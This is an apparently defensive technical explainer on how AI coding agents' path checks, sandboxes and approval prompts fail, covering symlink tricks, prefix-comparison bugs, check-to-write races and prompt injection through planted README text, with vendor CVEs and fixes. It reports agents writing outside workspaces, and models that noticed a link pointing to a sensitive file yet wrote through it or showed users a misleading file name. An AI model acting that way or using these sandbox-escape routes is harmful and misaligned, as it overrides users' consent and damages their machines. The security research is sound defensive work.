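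A user can also lose the protection unintentionally. According to Zed, if Ana approves write access to her home directory, the sandbox won't stop the agent from adding a malicious key to ~/.ssh. If bubblewrap is missing or can't start, Zed may run the command without a sandbox and put a warning in the tool's output. Some versions of Ubuntu restrict the kernel feature that bubblewrap relies on, so Ana may have to install an extra security profile before the sandbox works.

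A sandbox can also combine the two approaches. NemoClaw, an NVIDIA product, runs all of OpenClaw in a sandbox that uses both container mounts and Landlock. According to NVIDIA's *How do I prevent an AI coding agent from reading my SSH* (2026), the agent runs as an ordinary user and can write only to /sandbox, /tmp and /dev/null, which discards anything written to it. The sandbox sets these limits when it starts, and the agent can't change them while the sandbox is running.

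## Why do path checks let writes through?

A safe root protects Ana's .bashrc only if the agent's program checks paths correctly, and researchers keep finding programs that don't. Many of these programs allow a write outside the root even when the directories stay the same between the check and the write. A well-trained model may ignore a planted instruction 999 times in 1,000, but this kind of faulty check produces the same wrong result for the same path every time until someone fixes it.

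### Tools that skip the check

The simplest fault is failing to call a check that works. Theia, an Eclipse Foundation project for building code editors, includes an AI agent whose Agent Mode applies edits immediately. On 24 July 2026 a security researcher, zenniskayy (2026), in *[Eclipse Theia] Remote Code Execution via AI Agent-Mode workspace-escape file write*, reported that five of the agent's file-change tools could act outside the workspace.

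These tools join the model's path to the workspace path and use the result unchecked. If Ana ran Theia, a request for ../.bashrc would give /home/ana/app/../.bashrc, which the operating system would resolve to /home/ana/.bashrc when it wrote the file. A stricter function in the same source file rejects paths containing "..", but the write tools call one that doesn't. The code that writes to the disk doesn't check the path either. On Linux, Theia's built-in terminal starts a shell that reads .bashrc, so a line planted there would run the next time Ana opened a terminal in Theia.

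The researcher also gave three models a README with an injected instruction. Nemotron 3 Super requested a write outside the workspace, MiniMax M3 called the write tool only for a file inside the workspace, and Gemma 4 produced errors when it tried to call tools. Three models are too few to estimate how often models make such out-of-workspace requests, but Nemotron's request shows that a model's judgement can't replace the missing check.

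To fix this, zenniskayy proposes one path-checking function that every file-changing tool must use, and a second check at the point where the program writes or deletes. The second check covers future tools even if their developers forget the first.

OpenClaw has a shared library for this purpose but still left one operation unchecked. When a user created or updated an agent, the program appended text to IDENTITY.md, a file that describes the agent, without checking whether it was a link to a file outside the workspace. Anyone who could put a link there could redirect the text to another file. Version 2026.3.24 fixed this, according to OSV's *OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.24* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software.

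A program can also check one way of changing a file but not another. In Claude Code, allowing edits also implicitly allowed the shell commands that move and copy files within the workspace, and Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that the restrictions on protected files didn't properly cover those commands. The agent blocked a direct move onto its own settings file, but not the sequence of renaming the directory that held the file, editing the file under its new path, and renaming the directory back.

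Kernel rules can have the same gap if the agent's developers write them too narrowly. On macOS, several agents used Seatbelt to make the workspace writable except for certain settings files. The rules covered those files but not their parent directories, so a sandboxed command could prepare a settings file elsewhere in the workspace and rename its directory into place. A rule that protects a file therefore also has to cover the directories above it.

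### Comparing text instead of directories

Even when a program checks a path, it may compare the wrong things. The best-known case is the Filesystem MCP server, which Anthropic publishes for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. The server gives a model tools to read and write files in directories that the user lists. It accepted any path that began with the text of a permitted directory's path.

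The table shows what that test does with Ana's safe root, /home/ana/app, next to a comparison of whole components.

| Path after resolution | Does the text begin with "/home/ana/app"? | Are the first three components home, ana and app? |
|---|---|---|
| /home/ana/app/README.md | Yes | Yes |
| /home/ana/app-old/keys.txt | Yes | No |
| /home/ana/application.log | Yes | No |
| /home/ana/.bashrc | No | No |

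The text test is wrong in the second and third rows because it stops in the middle of a name. A component comparison avoids this by comparing whole names, so "app-old" doesn't match "app". Slashes mark where each name ends, because file names on Linux and macOS can't contain them. Adding a slash to the end of the root before comparing the text has much the same effect, as long as the program makes an exception for the root directory itself.

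The flaw is CVE-2025-53110 (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of software flaws). According to Beber's *EscapeRoute*, it was reported to Anthropic on 30 March 2025, Anthropic acknowledged the report on 1 May, and the patch came out on 1 July in version 2025.7.1. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes an independent discovery. In its example, a user who shares /mnt/finance/data unknowingly shares /mnt/finance/data-archived too. This is realistic, since people do name archives and old copies this way. The flaw would not have exposed Ana's .bashrc, as the last row shows.

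MCP's Python library now includes a function, safe_join, that avoids the problem. According to Model Context Protocol's *path_security*, the function resolves the base directory and the requested path, then compares their components to check that the requested path is inside the base. It rejects absolute paths because Python discards the base when joining it to an absolute path, so joining /data and /etc/passwd gives /etc/passwd.

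The same library has a simpler test for when the program doesn't know the base. It reads the path from left to right, adding one for each ordinary name and subtracting one for each "..", and reports an escape if the total ever falls below zero, so a/../b passes and a/../../b fails. The count is correct, but the test checks only the text of the path, so it would pass notes/.bashrc even if "notes" were a link to /home/ana. The documentation recommends safe_join for anything that opens a file.

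### Error handling that undoes a refusal

The Filesystem server did look for links. It resolved each path and refused if the real location was outside the permitted directories. But the code around that step cancelled the refusal, which is the flaw in CVE-2025-53109. Simplified, it worked like this:

```
check(path):
    try:
        real = resolve(path)
        if real is outside the roots: raise "access denied"
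        return real
    on any error:                    # meant for files that do not exist yet
        parent = resolve(directory that holds path)
        if parent is outside the roots: raise "access denied"
        return path
```

When the program can't resolve a path, it checks the parent directory instead. This is legitimate for a file that the tool is about to create, because the file has no real location yet. But the same handler also caught "access denied" errors, so the program fell back to checking the parent directory in those cases too.

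Suppose the stranger's project contains a link that leads to /home/ana/.bashrc. The program resolves the link, finds that the target is outside the root and raises an exception to refuse the path. The handler catches the exception and checks the directory that holds the link, /home/ana/app. That directory is inside the root, so the function returns the link's own path as safe. When the write tool opens that path, the kernel follows the link to .bashrc.

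The fix is for the function to pass the refusal to its caller, and to use the parent directory only if the error was a missing file. Beber reported the link flaw and the prefix flaw on the same day, and Anthropic patched both on 1 July 2025. The link flaw was more serious because it gave access to any file that the server's account could change. In the demonstration, a write to a macOS startup location opened Calculator at the next login.

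During the tests, Claude used a directory that was not on its list of permitted directories. It noticed this only afterward, and commented that this might be a security vulnerability.

### Files that do not exist yet

A missing file is hard to handle even when a program can tell the two errors apart. Many programs resolve paths with the standard function realpath, which fails if nothing exists at the end of the path. According to Ashkenazi and Tsukerman, most agents then fall back on the unresolved path.

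If the project in /home/ana/app contains a link called "notes" that leads to /home/ana, and Ana has no .bash_profile, then resolving /home/ana/app/notes/.bash_profile fails. The program checks the unresolved path instead and allows the write because that path begins with /home/ana/app. The kernel then follows the link and creates .bash_profile in Ana's home directory. Her existing files are safe from this fault, since their paths resolve successfully and reveal their real locations. But many programs look for optional startup files, so creating a new file can be as useful to an attacker as changing an existing one.

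Checking the parent directory, as the Filesystem server did, catches this case because the parent resolves to /home/ana. It misses a link placed directly in the workspace whose own target doesn't exist. The link's parent directory passes the check, and the program may mistake the link for a new file. OpenClaw's workspace-only mode had this fault. OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes how the first write through such a link could pass the check and create a file outside the workspace. The advisory mentions only the first write, presumably because the target exists after that and resolves normally.

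OpenClaw version 2026.2.26 determines where a link's missing target would be and checks that location, while still allowing links that stay inside the workspace. A related OSV advisory, published the same day, covers chains of links with missing targets, which affected apply_patch and other tools. The fix resolves each target through the directories that exist and blocks the write if the result is outside the workspace.

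When a sound resolver reaches a link on the way to a new file, it reads the link's target and continues from there, even if nothing exists at that location. If resolution fails for any reason other than a missing name, the program should refuse the write, because it can't determine where the write would go.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, resolved the target of each write but used the original path if resolution failed, instead of refusing the write. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026) describes this as one of two flaws that the security company Cato Networks found in the editor. Resolution could fail because the target didn't exist or because a directory on the path couldn't be read. Lack of read permission didn't prevent writing, so the second case put existing files at risk as well as new ones.

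One of those files was the helper program that starts Cursor's sandbox. Because of a single mistake in the agent's own path check, Cursor's write tool could replace that program, and later shell commands then ran with no sandbox. The kernel had enforced the sandbox's rules correctly until then. This is a strong reason to keep a sandbox's program files where the agent's account can't write.

Cursor 3.0, released on 2 April 2026, fixed both flaws. The official record of the symlink flaw, CVE-2026-50549, is MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026). It closely matches Cato's account, including the two causes of failure. Wiz's *GhostApproval* lists the same number for a different problem, also fixed in 3.0, in which an approval screen showed the link's path while the write went to its target. MITRE's description fits Cato's finding rather than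 Wiz's because it concerns writes that needed no approval.

The missing-file fault can also weaken a container. OpenClaw checks which host directories a user's configuration may mount into its sandbox. GitLab's *OpenClaw's sandbox bind validation could bypass allowed-root and blocked-path checks* (2026) reports that, in versions up to 2026.2.23, a path could get past this check if its parent directory was a symbolic link and its last component did not exist.

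### Several names for one file

Resolving links doesn't remove every alternative name for a file. macOS and Windows normally ignore case in file names, so mcp.json and MCP.json are the same file. Cursor asked the user before letting its agent change certain configuration files, some of which can start programs, but its check of the file names was case-sensitive. Lakera, an AI security company, found that a request with different capitalization could change a protected file without triggering the prompt. Cursor 1.7 puts paths into a standard form and ignores case when comparing them. The same mistake turned up in Cursor's command-line agent in October 2025, according to GCVE's *Cursor CLI Agent* (2025).

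Windows allows further names for the same file or directory. Its NTFS file system can keep a short name for each file so that very old programs can find it, and a directory called .agent may also have the name AGENT~1. NTFS also lets a file hold several streams of data, and a path that names the main stream explicitly leads to the same contents. Cursor's list of protected files covered neither form, according to Wiz's *CVE-2025-64108*. MITRE's *Cursor's Sensitive File Modification can Lead to NTFS Path Quirks* (2025) confirms that version 2.0 fixed this.

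These cases all concern lists of protected files because a denylist allows any path that doesn't match an entry, including a protected file under an unexpected name. With a safe root, a path that doesn't match is refused. If Ana's agent asks to edit /home/ana/APP/README.md on a system that ignores case, a case-sensitive comparison wrongly refuses a harmless edit, which is annoying but safe.

Hermes Agent's denylist failed in this way on macOS, where /etc is a link to /private/etc. Yu_Bao (2026), in *NousResearch hermes-agent 0.8.0 Path Write Protection Bypass*, reported that the program resolved links in the requested path but not in the denylist entries. A request for /etc/hosts became /private/etc/hosts, which matched no entry on the list, so the write tools allowed it. The practical danger was small because an ordinary account can't change most files in /etc. OSV's *NousResearch hermes-agent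 file_tools.py _check_sensitive_path symlink* (2026) rates the flaw low severity and lists 0.9.0 as the fixed version.

Hard links can fool even a safe root. A resolver can follow a symbolic link to its target, but a hard link is just as much a name for the file as the original, so a file elsewhere in Ana's home directory could also have a name inside /home/ana/app. Resolving that name gives the same path. OpenClaw's workspace check had this gap until version 2026.2.25, which, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25512*, rejects a file if the last part of its path is a hard link. Git doesn't store hard links, so a cloned project can't include one, but a shell command can create one.

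A program can check a file that already exists more reliably by using the number the operating system gives each file. This number stays the same whichever name a program uses, so the program can compare the requested file's number with those of the protected files. A file that doesn't exist yet has no number, so the program has to apply the file system's own rules about names.

### A boundary that the attacker can move

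A program can carry out every step correctly and still fail if an attacker can influence where the root is. In Cato's other finding, CVE-2026-50548, Cursor's sandbox let each shell command write to the directory it ran in, normally the project. But the model could set that directory through an optional argument to the terminal tool, and Cursor added it to the writable list without checking it. A model following planted text could therefore set its own sandbox boundary, which the kernel then enforced.

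Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the terminal, had almost the same fault, which OpenAI fixed more than six months before Cursor did. OSV's *Codex has sandbox bypass due to bug in path configuration logic* (2025) says that versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could treat a working directory generated by the model as the sandbox's writable root. The bug did not affect the block on network access. Since version 0.39.0, Codex has based the boundary on the directory where the user started the session. A command can still run in another directory, but that does not give it permission to write there.

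Ravia says that Cursor's team rejected both of Cato's findings on 23 February 2026, four days after the report, because their threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers. The security team reopened them after an appeal. The rejection shows how the fault could arise. A developer who assumes the program chooses the working directory has no reason to check it, but in an agent the model supplies it, and the model may have just read a stranger's web page.

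The path to a root directory can stay the same while the directory it leads to changes. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that Claude Code's sandbox built new rules for each command, and resolved the links in its list of writable directories each time. One of those directories was at a fixed location under /tmp, where sandboxed code could put a link. If the link led to the top of the directory tree, the next command's rules allowed writes everywhere. The program should resolve the root, as step 3 of a sound check requires for any path, but it should do so only once, before any untrusted code has run, and keep the result.

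### How common are these faults?

Ashkenazi and Tsukerman of Palo Alto Networks listed 43 reports of file-system flaws in 15 products at the Black Hat Asia security conference in 2026, although their figures for each product add up to 42. Cursor had the most, with eight, followed by Claude Code and Codex with six each. Nine of the reports led to CVE numbers, five of them reserved but not yet public. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman also made 13 reports of sandbox escapes in five products, and one CVE number came from these.

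Every type of flaw that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found was present in many agents, so the flaws look like the ordinary result of writing path checks by hand rather than one company's carelessness. The division between file-system flaws and sandbox escapes is less informative than this spread across products. They note that most of the file-system flaws are also sandbox escapes, because the sandbox often covers only the terminal tool.

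The report counts are a poor guide to which agent is safest, because they depend on how long the researchers spent on each product. A product with one report may have had less attention. Whether a flaw gets a CVE number also depends on the vendor. The six file-system reports on Claude Code led to no CVE numbers, and the eight on Cursor led to three. The researchers say that large vendors fixed flaws quickly but were slow to assign numbers.

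The counts also don't show how often attacks succeed. Measuring that would require knowing how many times attackers tried, how often the model followed the planted text, and how many users still had the faulty version. A report shows only that the write goes through once the model asks for it. Severity scores don't measure success rates either, because they rate the damage an attack could do. Cato gives both Cursor flaws 9.8 out of 10, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked known exploitation of the link flaw as "none" on the day MITRE published the flaw's record.

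## What if the path changes between the check and the write?

Even if a safe-root check follows every link, compares whole path components and refuses on every error, a write can still reach Ana's .bashrc. The check is valid only for the directories as they were when it ran. If code in the workspace rearranges them before the program writes, the approved path may lead to a different file. This is a check-to-write race, a type of time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw.

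### A path is a set of directions

To open /home/ana/app/dotfiles/.bashrc, the kernel starts at "/", finds "home" there, looks for "ana" inside it, and continues to the last name. It repeats this lookup each time a program uses the path, using the directory entries that exist at that moment. The check and the write each do their own lookup, so they can reach different files if an entry changes in between.

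Suppose the stranger's project has a directory of sample settings called dotfiles, and the agent sets out to correct the sample .bashrc in it.

| Step | What happens | Where the path leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | The agent's program resolves the path, finds it inside the safe root and approves the write | /home/ana/app/dotfiles/.bashrc |
| 2. Change | A test script replaces the dotfiles directory with a link to /home/ana | /home/ana/.bashrc |
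| 3. Write | The agent's program opens the same path and writes | /home/ana/.bashrc |

Writing to the resolved path doesn't help, because there was no link to follow in step 1 and the resolved path is the same string as the original. In a log of the agent's tool calls, the write would look like an ordinary edit inside the safe root.

### Who can change the directories

Step 2 needs the stronger attacker, whose code is running in the workspace while the write tool works. A test script, for example, can replace a directory between the check and the write, which a README alone can't do.

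Where the tools run determines whether the race helps that attacker. A script running on the host without a sandbox doesn't need the race. If the write tool runs in the same container as the shell, as with Hermes's Docker backend, the changed path points elsewhere in that container, which the script could normally reach anyway.

The race matters when a sandboxed terminal tool and an unsandboxed write tool share a workspace. A script running in the terminal can redirect a path in the workspace after the check, so that the write tool changes a file outside it. The sandbox would stop the script from changing that file directly.

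An earlier flaw in Claude Code shows that this combination can be dangerous even without precise timing. Before version 2.1.64, a sandboxed command could create a symbolic link in the workspace that pointed outside it. When Claude Code later wrote to a path through that link, its unsandboxed process wrote to the target without asking the user. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, notes that neither the command nor the unsandboxed process could write outside the workspace on its own. To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to get untrusted content into the model's context to trigger the sandboxed code. Claude Code's automatic updates delivered the fix.

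OSV's advisory for the flaw, *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026), lists a severity score of 10.0, the maximum, under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 7.7 under version 4.0. The 3.1 score is based on an attack that needs no action from the user. The 4.0 score is based on an attack that needs some passive involvement by the user and certain conditions to hold already, which seems closer to how people use a coding agent.

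In that flaw, the link could exist well before the write, so a sound check just before writing would have found it. In a race, the link appears only after the check finishes.

### The race in Claude Code 2.1.217

In July 2026 CodeAnt AI, a security company, found such a race in Claude Code 2.1.217 on macOS. Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* traces it to the order of operations in the Edit tool, which runs outside the Seatbelt sandbox that confines shell commands on macOS. The tool resolved the target's path when it requested permission, then resolved it again and compared the results. It then created any missing directories, wrote a temporary file and moved that file into place. These steps looked up the path by name again, so sandboxed code could replace one of the target's parent directories with a link after the last comparison.

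CodeAnt ran five test cases with disposable files and a scripted stand-in for the model:

| Test case | Result |
|---|---|
| The Edit tool tries to change a file outside the workspace | Claude Code denies permission |
| Sandboxed code tries to change the outside file itself | The kernel refuses |
| The Edit tool uses the prepared path, and nothing changes the directories | The outside file stays as it was |
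| The Edit tool uses the same path, and sandboxed code changes a parent directory after the check | The tool replaces the outside file, with no permission denials recorded |
| The outside file is source code in a neighbouring project that a development tool is watching | The tool replaces the file, and the watcher runs the new code on the host |

The result is convincing because the first three rows show that the permission check and the sandbox both worked, and that the path was harmless until a directory changed.

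Both the overwrite and the watcher case succeeded in three consecutive clean runs. Three runs is a small sample, but many races succeed only occasionally, so three out of three suggests that the attacker's code could time the change instead of relying on luck. The runs don't measure how often a real model would make the edit the attacker needs, because a script supplied the tool calls. Anthropic asked for a realistic route from a malicious project to the race, and the next day CodeAnt supplied one that begins with a developer asking Claude to run the tests and fix a failure.

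Anthropic confirmed the behaviour on 24 July, two days after the report, and rated it high severity, with a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7. The flaw let an attacker change any file outside the workspace that the user's account could write to. To run code on the host, the attacker also needed something that would load the changed file, such as a watcher, a reloader or a build service, so CodeAnt did not call the flaw critical. That condition is fairly easy to meet, though, because any shell that reads a startup file is enough.

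According to Jha, the user also has to be working on an untrusted project, with shell commands running in the sandbox and edits inside the workspace approved automatically. CodeAnt read the code for Claude Code's Write tool and found the same order of operations, but did not reproduce the race there.

When Jha's account appeared, Anthropic had not publicly confirmed a fix. In Claude Code's changelog, Anthropic (2026) describes two later changes that bear on the same boundary, but doesn't present either as the repair for this race:

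- On 28 August it changed how Claude Code creates and reads back the files that hold shell output, so that a sandboxed command can't redirect or replace them. Three days later it fixed shell commands failing on some Macs with an error about a moved or linked directory. That was probably a side effect, and it shows how easily a strict check can block legitimate work.
- On 30 October it added a setting that makes the file-editing tools refuse paths outside the working directories in every permission mode. Against a race, this helps only if the refusal applies to the file that the tool actually opens, and not just to the path it checked earlier.

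Anyone relying on the Edit tool to stay inside an untrusted workspace on macOS therefore can't assume that a newer version has closed this gap.

### Why a second check doesn't close the gap

Claude Code already checked the path twice. The second check shortened the time in which a change could go unnoticed, but the program still did other work between that check and the write. Jha recommends moving the check to immediately before the write as an extra precaution. This would shorten the gap further, but the check and the write would still look up the path separately, and the operating system could let another process run between the two lookups.

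A short gap also gives less protection than it seems to, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 writes. An agent can easily make that many writes in a long session.

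Protecting only the last component of the path also fails, because an attacker can replace a directory above it with a symbolic link. On Unix systems, opening a file with the O_NOFOLLOW option fails if the last component is a symbolic link. In the timeline above, that component is ".bashrc", which is an ordinary file both before and after the change. The link is one level up, at "dotfiles", where the option has no effect. Claude Code's writer protected the last component in a similar way, and the attacker's code changed a parent directory instead.

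### Writing through open handles

The fix is to avoid looking up the whole path again. When a program opens a directory, the kernel gives it a handle (on Unix, a file descriptor) that refers to the directory itself, not its name. If someone then renames the directory and puts a link in its place, the handle still refers to the original. The program can ask the kernel to find, create or rename entries in that directory through the handle.

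A safe writer opens the workspace once, before any untrusted code runs, and does everything else relative to handles that it has checked:

```
root = open_directory("/home/ana/app")    # keep this handle

safe_write(path, content):
    names = components of path, relative to root
    if path is absolute or any name is "..": refuse

    dir = root
    for each name except the last:
        if dir has no entry called name:
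            create directory name inside dir
        dir = open name inside dir, refusing links

    temp = create a new, randomly named file inside dir
    write content to temp
    rename temp to the last name, inside dir
```

On Unix, "inside dir" stands for system calls such as openat, mkdirat and renameat, which take a directory handle along with a name. In the timeline, if a script replaces dotfiles with a link before the program opens it, the open call fails. If the script does this afterwards, the program already has a handle to the real directory and writes there. Ana's .bashrc is unchanged in both cases.

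The script might also move the real directory while the program holds a handle to it, and the write would then go wherever the directory went. This gains the script little, because it can only move a directory to places where the sandbox already lets it write. The final rename is also safe, because if the last part of the path is a symbolic link, renaming a file over it replaces the link and leaves its target unchanged.

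Every step has to work this way. Jha recommends using the same writer for every tool that changes files from outside the sandbox. If a program has to reopen something by name, it should compare the device and file numbers with those it recorded earlier.

One unprotected step can leave file operations open to this race, even when other steps are protected. Vulners' *CVE-2026-32977 OpenClaw &lt; 2026.3.11* reports that, before version 2026.3.11, the final move in one of OpenClaw's sandbox write operations used a path that was not anchored to a handle, which left it open to a race on the parent directories. Later that month, OpenClaw fixed a similar gap in apply_patch, in version 2026.3.31 according to OSV's *GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw*. In workspace-only mode, file removal and directory creation had still checked first and acted afterwards, although OpenClaw had handle-based defences elsewhere.

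### Letting Linux do the lookup

The pseudocode rejects every link in a parent directory, including harmless ones between two folders of the same project. Since version 5.6, Linux has had a system call, openat2, that can allow those links and still keep the lookup inside a directory. The program passes a directory handle, a relative path and the flag RESOLVE_BENEATH. The kernel follows the path, and the call fails if any step leads outside that directory or if the path or any link in it is absolute. Because the kernel checks the path and opens the file in the same call, the program doesn't need to look up the path again after the check.

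A directory may move even during a single lookup. This is a problem mainly for "..", since the parent of a directory that has just moved may be outside the root. If the kernel can't confirm that a ".." stayed inside the root, the call fails with an error and the program can try again, according to *openat2(2)*, the call's manual page.

Another flag, RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS, rejects links anywhere in the path, while O_NOFOLLOW rejects a link only in the last component. RESOLVE_IN_ROOT treats the directory as "/" for one call, which makes it much more like a real chroot than a safe root is. An absolute link to /home/ana/.bashrc would then resolve to a path inside the workspace. For an agent, RESOLVE_BENEATH seems the better choice because it reports an attempted escape as an error.

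openat2 can open and create files, but it can't rename them. A tool that replaces files by renaming can still use openat2 to get a handle to the parent directory, then create and rename the temporary file relative to that handle. openat2 is specific to Linux, so it wouldn't have been available to Claude Code's Edit tool on macOS. FreeBSD has an equivalent flag, which replaced an earlier flag that was effectively insecure because of a bug.

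### Go's os.Root and PicoClaw

Version 1.24 of the Go programming language added os.Root, a type that represents an open directory and has methods for opening and creating files in it. These methods accept names relative to the root and follow links only if they stay inside it. Neil (2025) explains in *Traversal-resistant file APIs* that, on Unix, os.Root holds a handle to the directory and uses the openat family of calls. This is safer, but it makes paths with many components much slower to open. Neil suggests that code that joins a fixed directory to a name from outside should probably use os.Root.

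PicoClaw, an AI agent written in Go, adopted os.Root for its file tools in February 2026. Its documentation also shows a conventional path check, which resolves links, compares the result with the workspace and returns the path for later use. That check is open to a race, and because it ignores errors from the resolver, it also has the missing-file fault described earlier. With os.Root, the tool opens the file through the workspace's handle, so neither problem arises in the same way.

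PicoClaw's users can still reopen the gap between the check and the write by listing patterns for permitted paths outside the workspace. PicoClaw warns that these paths bypass the restriction. It compares the path's text with the pattern, then uses ordinary file operations, which follow links. The terminal tool also lacks the protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-16082 Detail* records a check-to-use race in PicoClaw's command execution, in versions up to 0.2.9.

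Docker's agent also uses os.Root. According to Docker, each directory on the agent's list of permitted locations becomes a root, so an attempt to escape it fails during the file operation as well as during the earlier path check. If the user has set such a list, the agent rejects links with missing targets, including links in parent directories.

The library has had flaws of its own. In July 2026, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) disclosed that os.Root could follow a link out of the root if the path ended in a slash. The developers had assumed that O_NOFOLLOW would prevent this, but Go's record of the repair explains that the slash makes the kernel follow the link anyway. Three months earlier, OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) had reported a race in the method that changes a file's permissions. The method relied on a Linux call that silently ignored the option not to follow links.

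These flaws aren't a reason to prefer a hand-written check, because one correction to a shared library can repair every program that uses it, whereas agents with their own checks each need a separate fix. But a Go program normally contains its own copy of the standard library, so Ana gets the correction only after the agent's developers rebuild it with a fixed version of Go (1.25.12 or 1.26.5 for the trailing-slash flaw) and she installs the new build.

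### OpenClaw's optional helper

These races are harder to prevent in Node.js, a common platform for JavaScript, because its file-system interface lacks the openat family of calls. Neil notes that even os.Root is open to races when Go uses that interface. OpenClaw's fs-safe library is written for Node.js, so it runs a separate Python process to perform some operations relative to handles.

The helper covers renaming, removing, creating and listing directory entries, and some writes. It is off by default in OpenClaw for three stated reasons. The main program should not start a long-running Python process unless the operator has asked for one. The extra protection is considered unnecessary for most installations. The software also behaves more predictably across desktops, containers, automated builds and bundled apps without Python.

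The second reason holds if everything runs inside one container or the agent reads only trusted material. It is weaker if sandboxed commands share a workspace with file tools on the host, because the race then gives an attacker new rights. OpenClaw recommends the helper where untrusted local processes can change the same directories, but says only that it narrows the gap.

A user who depends on the helper should set it to "require". With "auto", OpenClaw silently falls back to Node.js operations if Python can't start, so the user may not know that the protection is missing.

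Without the helper, fs-safe keeps the other protections described earlier. OpenClaw's documentation for the library also lists a check on a file's identity after a write. This check can reveal a problem, but the program may already have replaced the wrong file. According to the documentation, calls that only test whether a file exists or list a directory can't guarantee that a later operation will reach the same object.

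### Hard links and mounts inside the root

A handle keeps the program in the right directory, but a hard link there can still point to a file that also exists outside it. If /home/ana/app contained a hard link to Ana's startup file, .bashrc, editing the link in place would change .bashrc too. The pseudocode avoids this by writing a new file and renaming it over the link, which replaces only the name in the workspace and leaves .bashrc unchanged.

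Hard links can't cross partitions, so a workspace on its own partition can't contain a hard link to a file in Ana's home directory on another. docs.rs' *path_jail 0.4.0*, the documentation for a Rust path-checking library, suggests using either a separate partition or a container. Linux also doesn't allow creating a hard link between two mounts, even if both show the same file system. A sandbox that mounts the project separately therefore prevents commands inside it from creating such a link, but they can still use one that already exists.

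Mounts are a gap too. If Ana has bind-mounted a shared folder at /home/ana/app/data, a lookup with RESOLVE_BENEATH can enter it because its path is beneath the root. The same is true of os.Root, which, according to Go's documentation, also doesn't block device files or the special files under /proc. Neil justifies allowing bind mounts on the grounds that os.Root defends against things an ordinary user can create, such as links, while creating a bind mount requires superuser rights.

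That is a reasonable defence against an attacker, but it doesn't cover a mount that Ana made herself and forgot about. On Linux she could use an agent that sets RESOLVE_NO_XDEV, which stops a lookup from crossing any mount point. The agent's write tool couldn't then change anything in the shared folder, even when she wanted it to.

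## Does asking the user to approve each write help?

Path rules can't be used to distinguish changes Ana wants from changes she doesn't. If she asks her agent to add a setting to /home/ana/.bashrc, the tool call looks much like one prompted by instructions in a stranger's README. Many agents therefore ask the user before making writes that their rules neither allow nor block. This helps only if the approval prompt identifies the right file and the user reads the prompt, and studies from 2026 found that both conditions can fail.

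### What the user has to see

Agents differ in when they ask for approval. Since its August 2025 release, the code editor VS Code has by default asked before its agent edits common system folders, files outside the workspace, or dotfiles (files such as .bashrc whose names begin with a dot), according to Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025). Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026).

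Ana can give meaningful consent only if the prompt shows her the resolved path, because a link's name doesn't show which file will change. Wiz also advises developers to warn explicitly when that path is outside the workspace, and to write nothing to disk until the user has answered. Ana needs to see the path even if the prompt shows her the new text, because a line that looks like a harmless value in a project's settings file may be a working command in a shell startup file.

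### The GhostApproval tests

Wiz, a cloud security company, tested six coding agents against these requirements in early 2026 and published the results on 8 July under the name GhostApproval. Its test repository contained a symbolic link named project_settings.json, which looked like a settings file but pointed to a sensitive file in the user's home directory. The README asked the agent to add a line to it. In one version, the link pointed to the list of SSH keys that may log in to the account, which helps an attacker only if the machine accepts SSH connections from outside. In another, it pointed to the startup file for zsh, the usual shell on macOS, and an attack through that file needs no such connection.

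All six agents could write through a link to a file outside the workspace, but they treated the user differently:

- Claude Code, Cursor and Google Antigravity asked first, but named the link instead of its target. The user saw a request to edit project_settings.json, and accepting it changed the sensitive file.
- Amazon Q Developer and Windsurf wrote to the file first. Amazon Q then offered an Undo button and Windsurf showed Accept and Reject, by which time the attacker's line was already in place.
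- Augment showed no prompt at all. It also read a file of fake cloud credentials through a link and displayed the contents in the chat.

An agent that already waits for the user's answer before writing needs to show the resolved path in its prompt. Amazon Q and Windsurf also had to delay the write until the user replied, because showing the correct path beside an Undo button would be too late to prevent the write.

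In three of the agents, the model had detected something odd. Amazon Q identified the link in its reasoning and wrote through it anyway. Claude Code described the file in its reasoning as a link to Claude's own settings file, but asked the user only whether to edit project_settings.json. Augment correctly called the file a zsh configuration file in its chat message, then added the line.

The program probably builds the approval prompt from the path in the tool call, so the user never sees what the model detected. Showing the user the model's reasoning would be a poor fix because the model is following the README's instructions at that point. The program can resolve the path itself and get the same result every time.

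The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) reports no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack.

### What the vendors did

Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the reports as vulnerabilities and fixed them. In *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), AWS attributes Amazon's flaw to a missing check on links that lead outside the workspace. AWS offers no workaround, so users need the new version, which most installations download automatically.

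Augment's position is less clear. Augment Code's *What's New* (2026) records that since 14 September its editor extensions have asked before the agent views files that look sensitive, such as private keys. The entries from September to November don't mention a fix for writes through links. They also leave unclear whether the extensions judge a link by its own name or its target's. A check of the link's name might miss the one in Wiz's test, which was called config.json but pointed to credentials.

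| Agent | What Wiz found | Response and latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Wrote first, then offered Undo | Fixed on 27 May 2026 in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Google Antigravity | The prompt named the link | Fixed on 22 May 2026; CVE number still pending in July |
| Cursor | The prompt named the link | Fixed in version 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
| Augment | Wrote without a prompt | Acknowledged the report; no fix by 8 July, and none in the release notes from September to November |
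| Windsurf | Wrote first, then showed Accept and Reject | Acknowledged the report on 23 June; no fix by 8 July |
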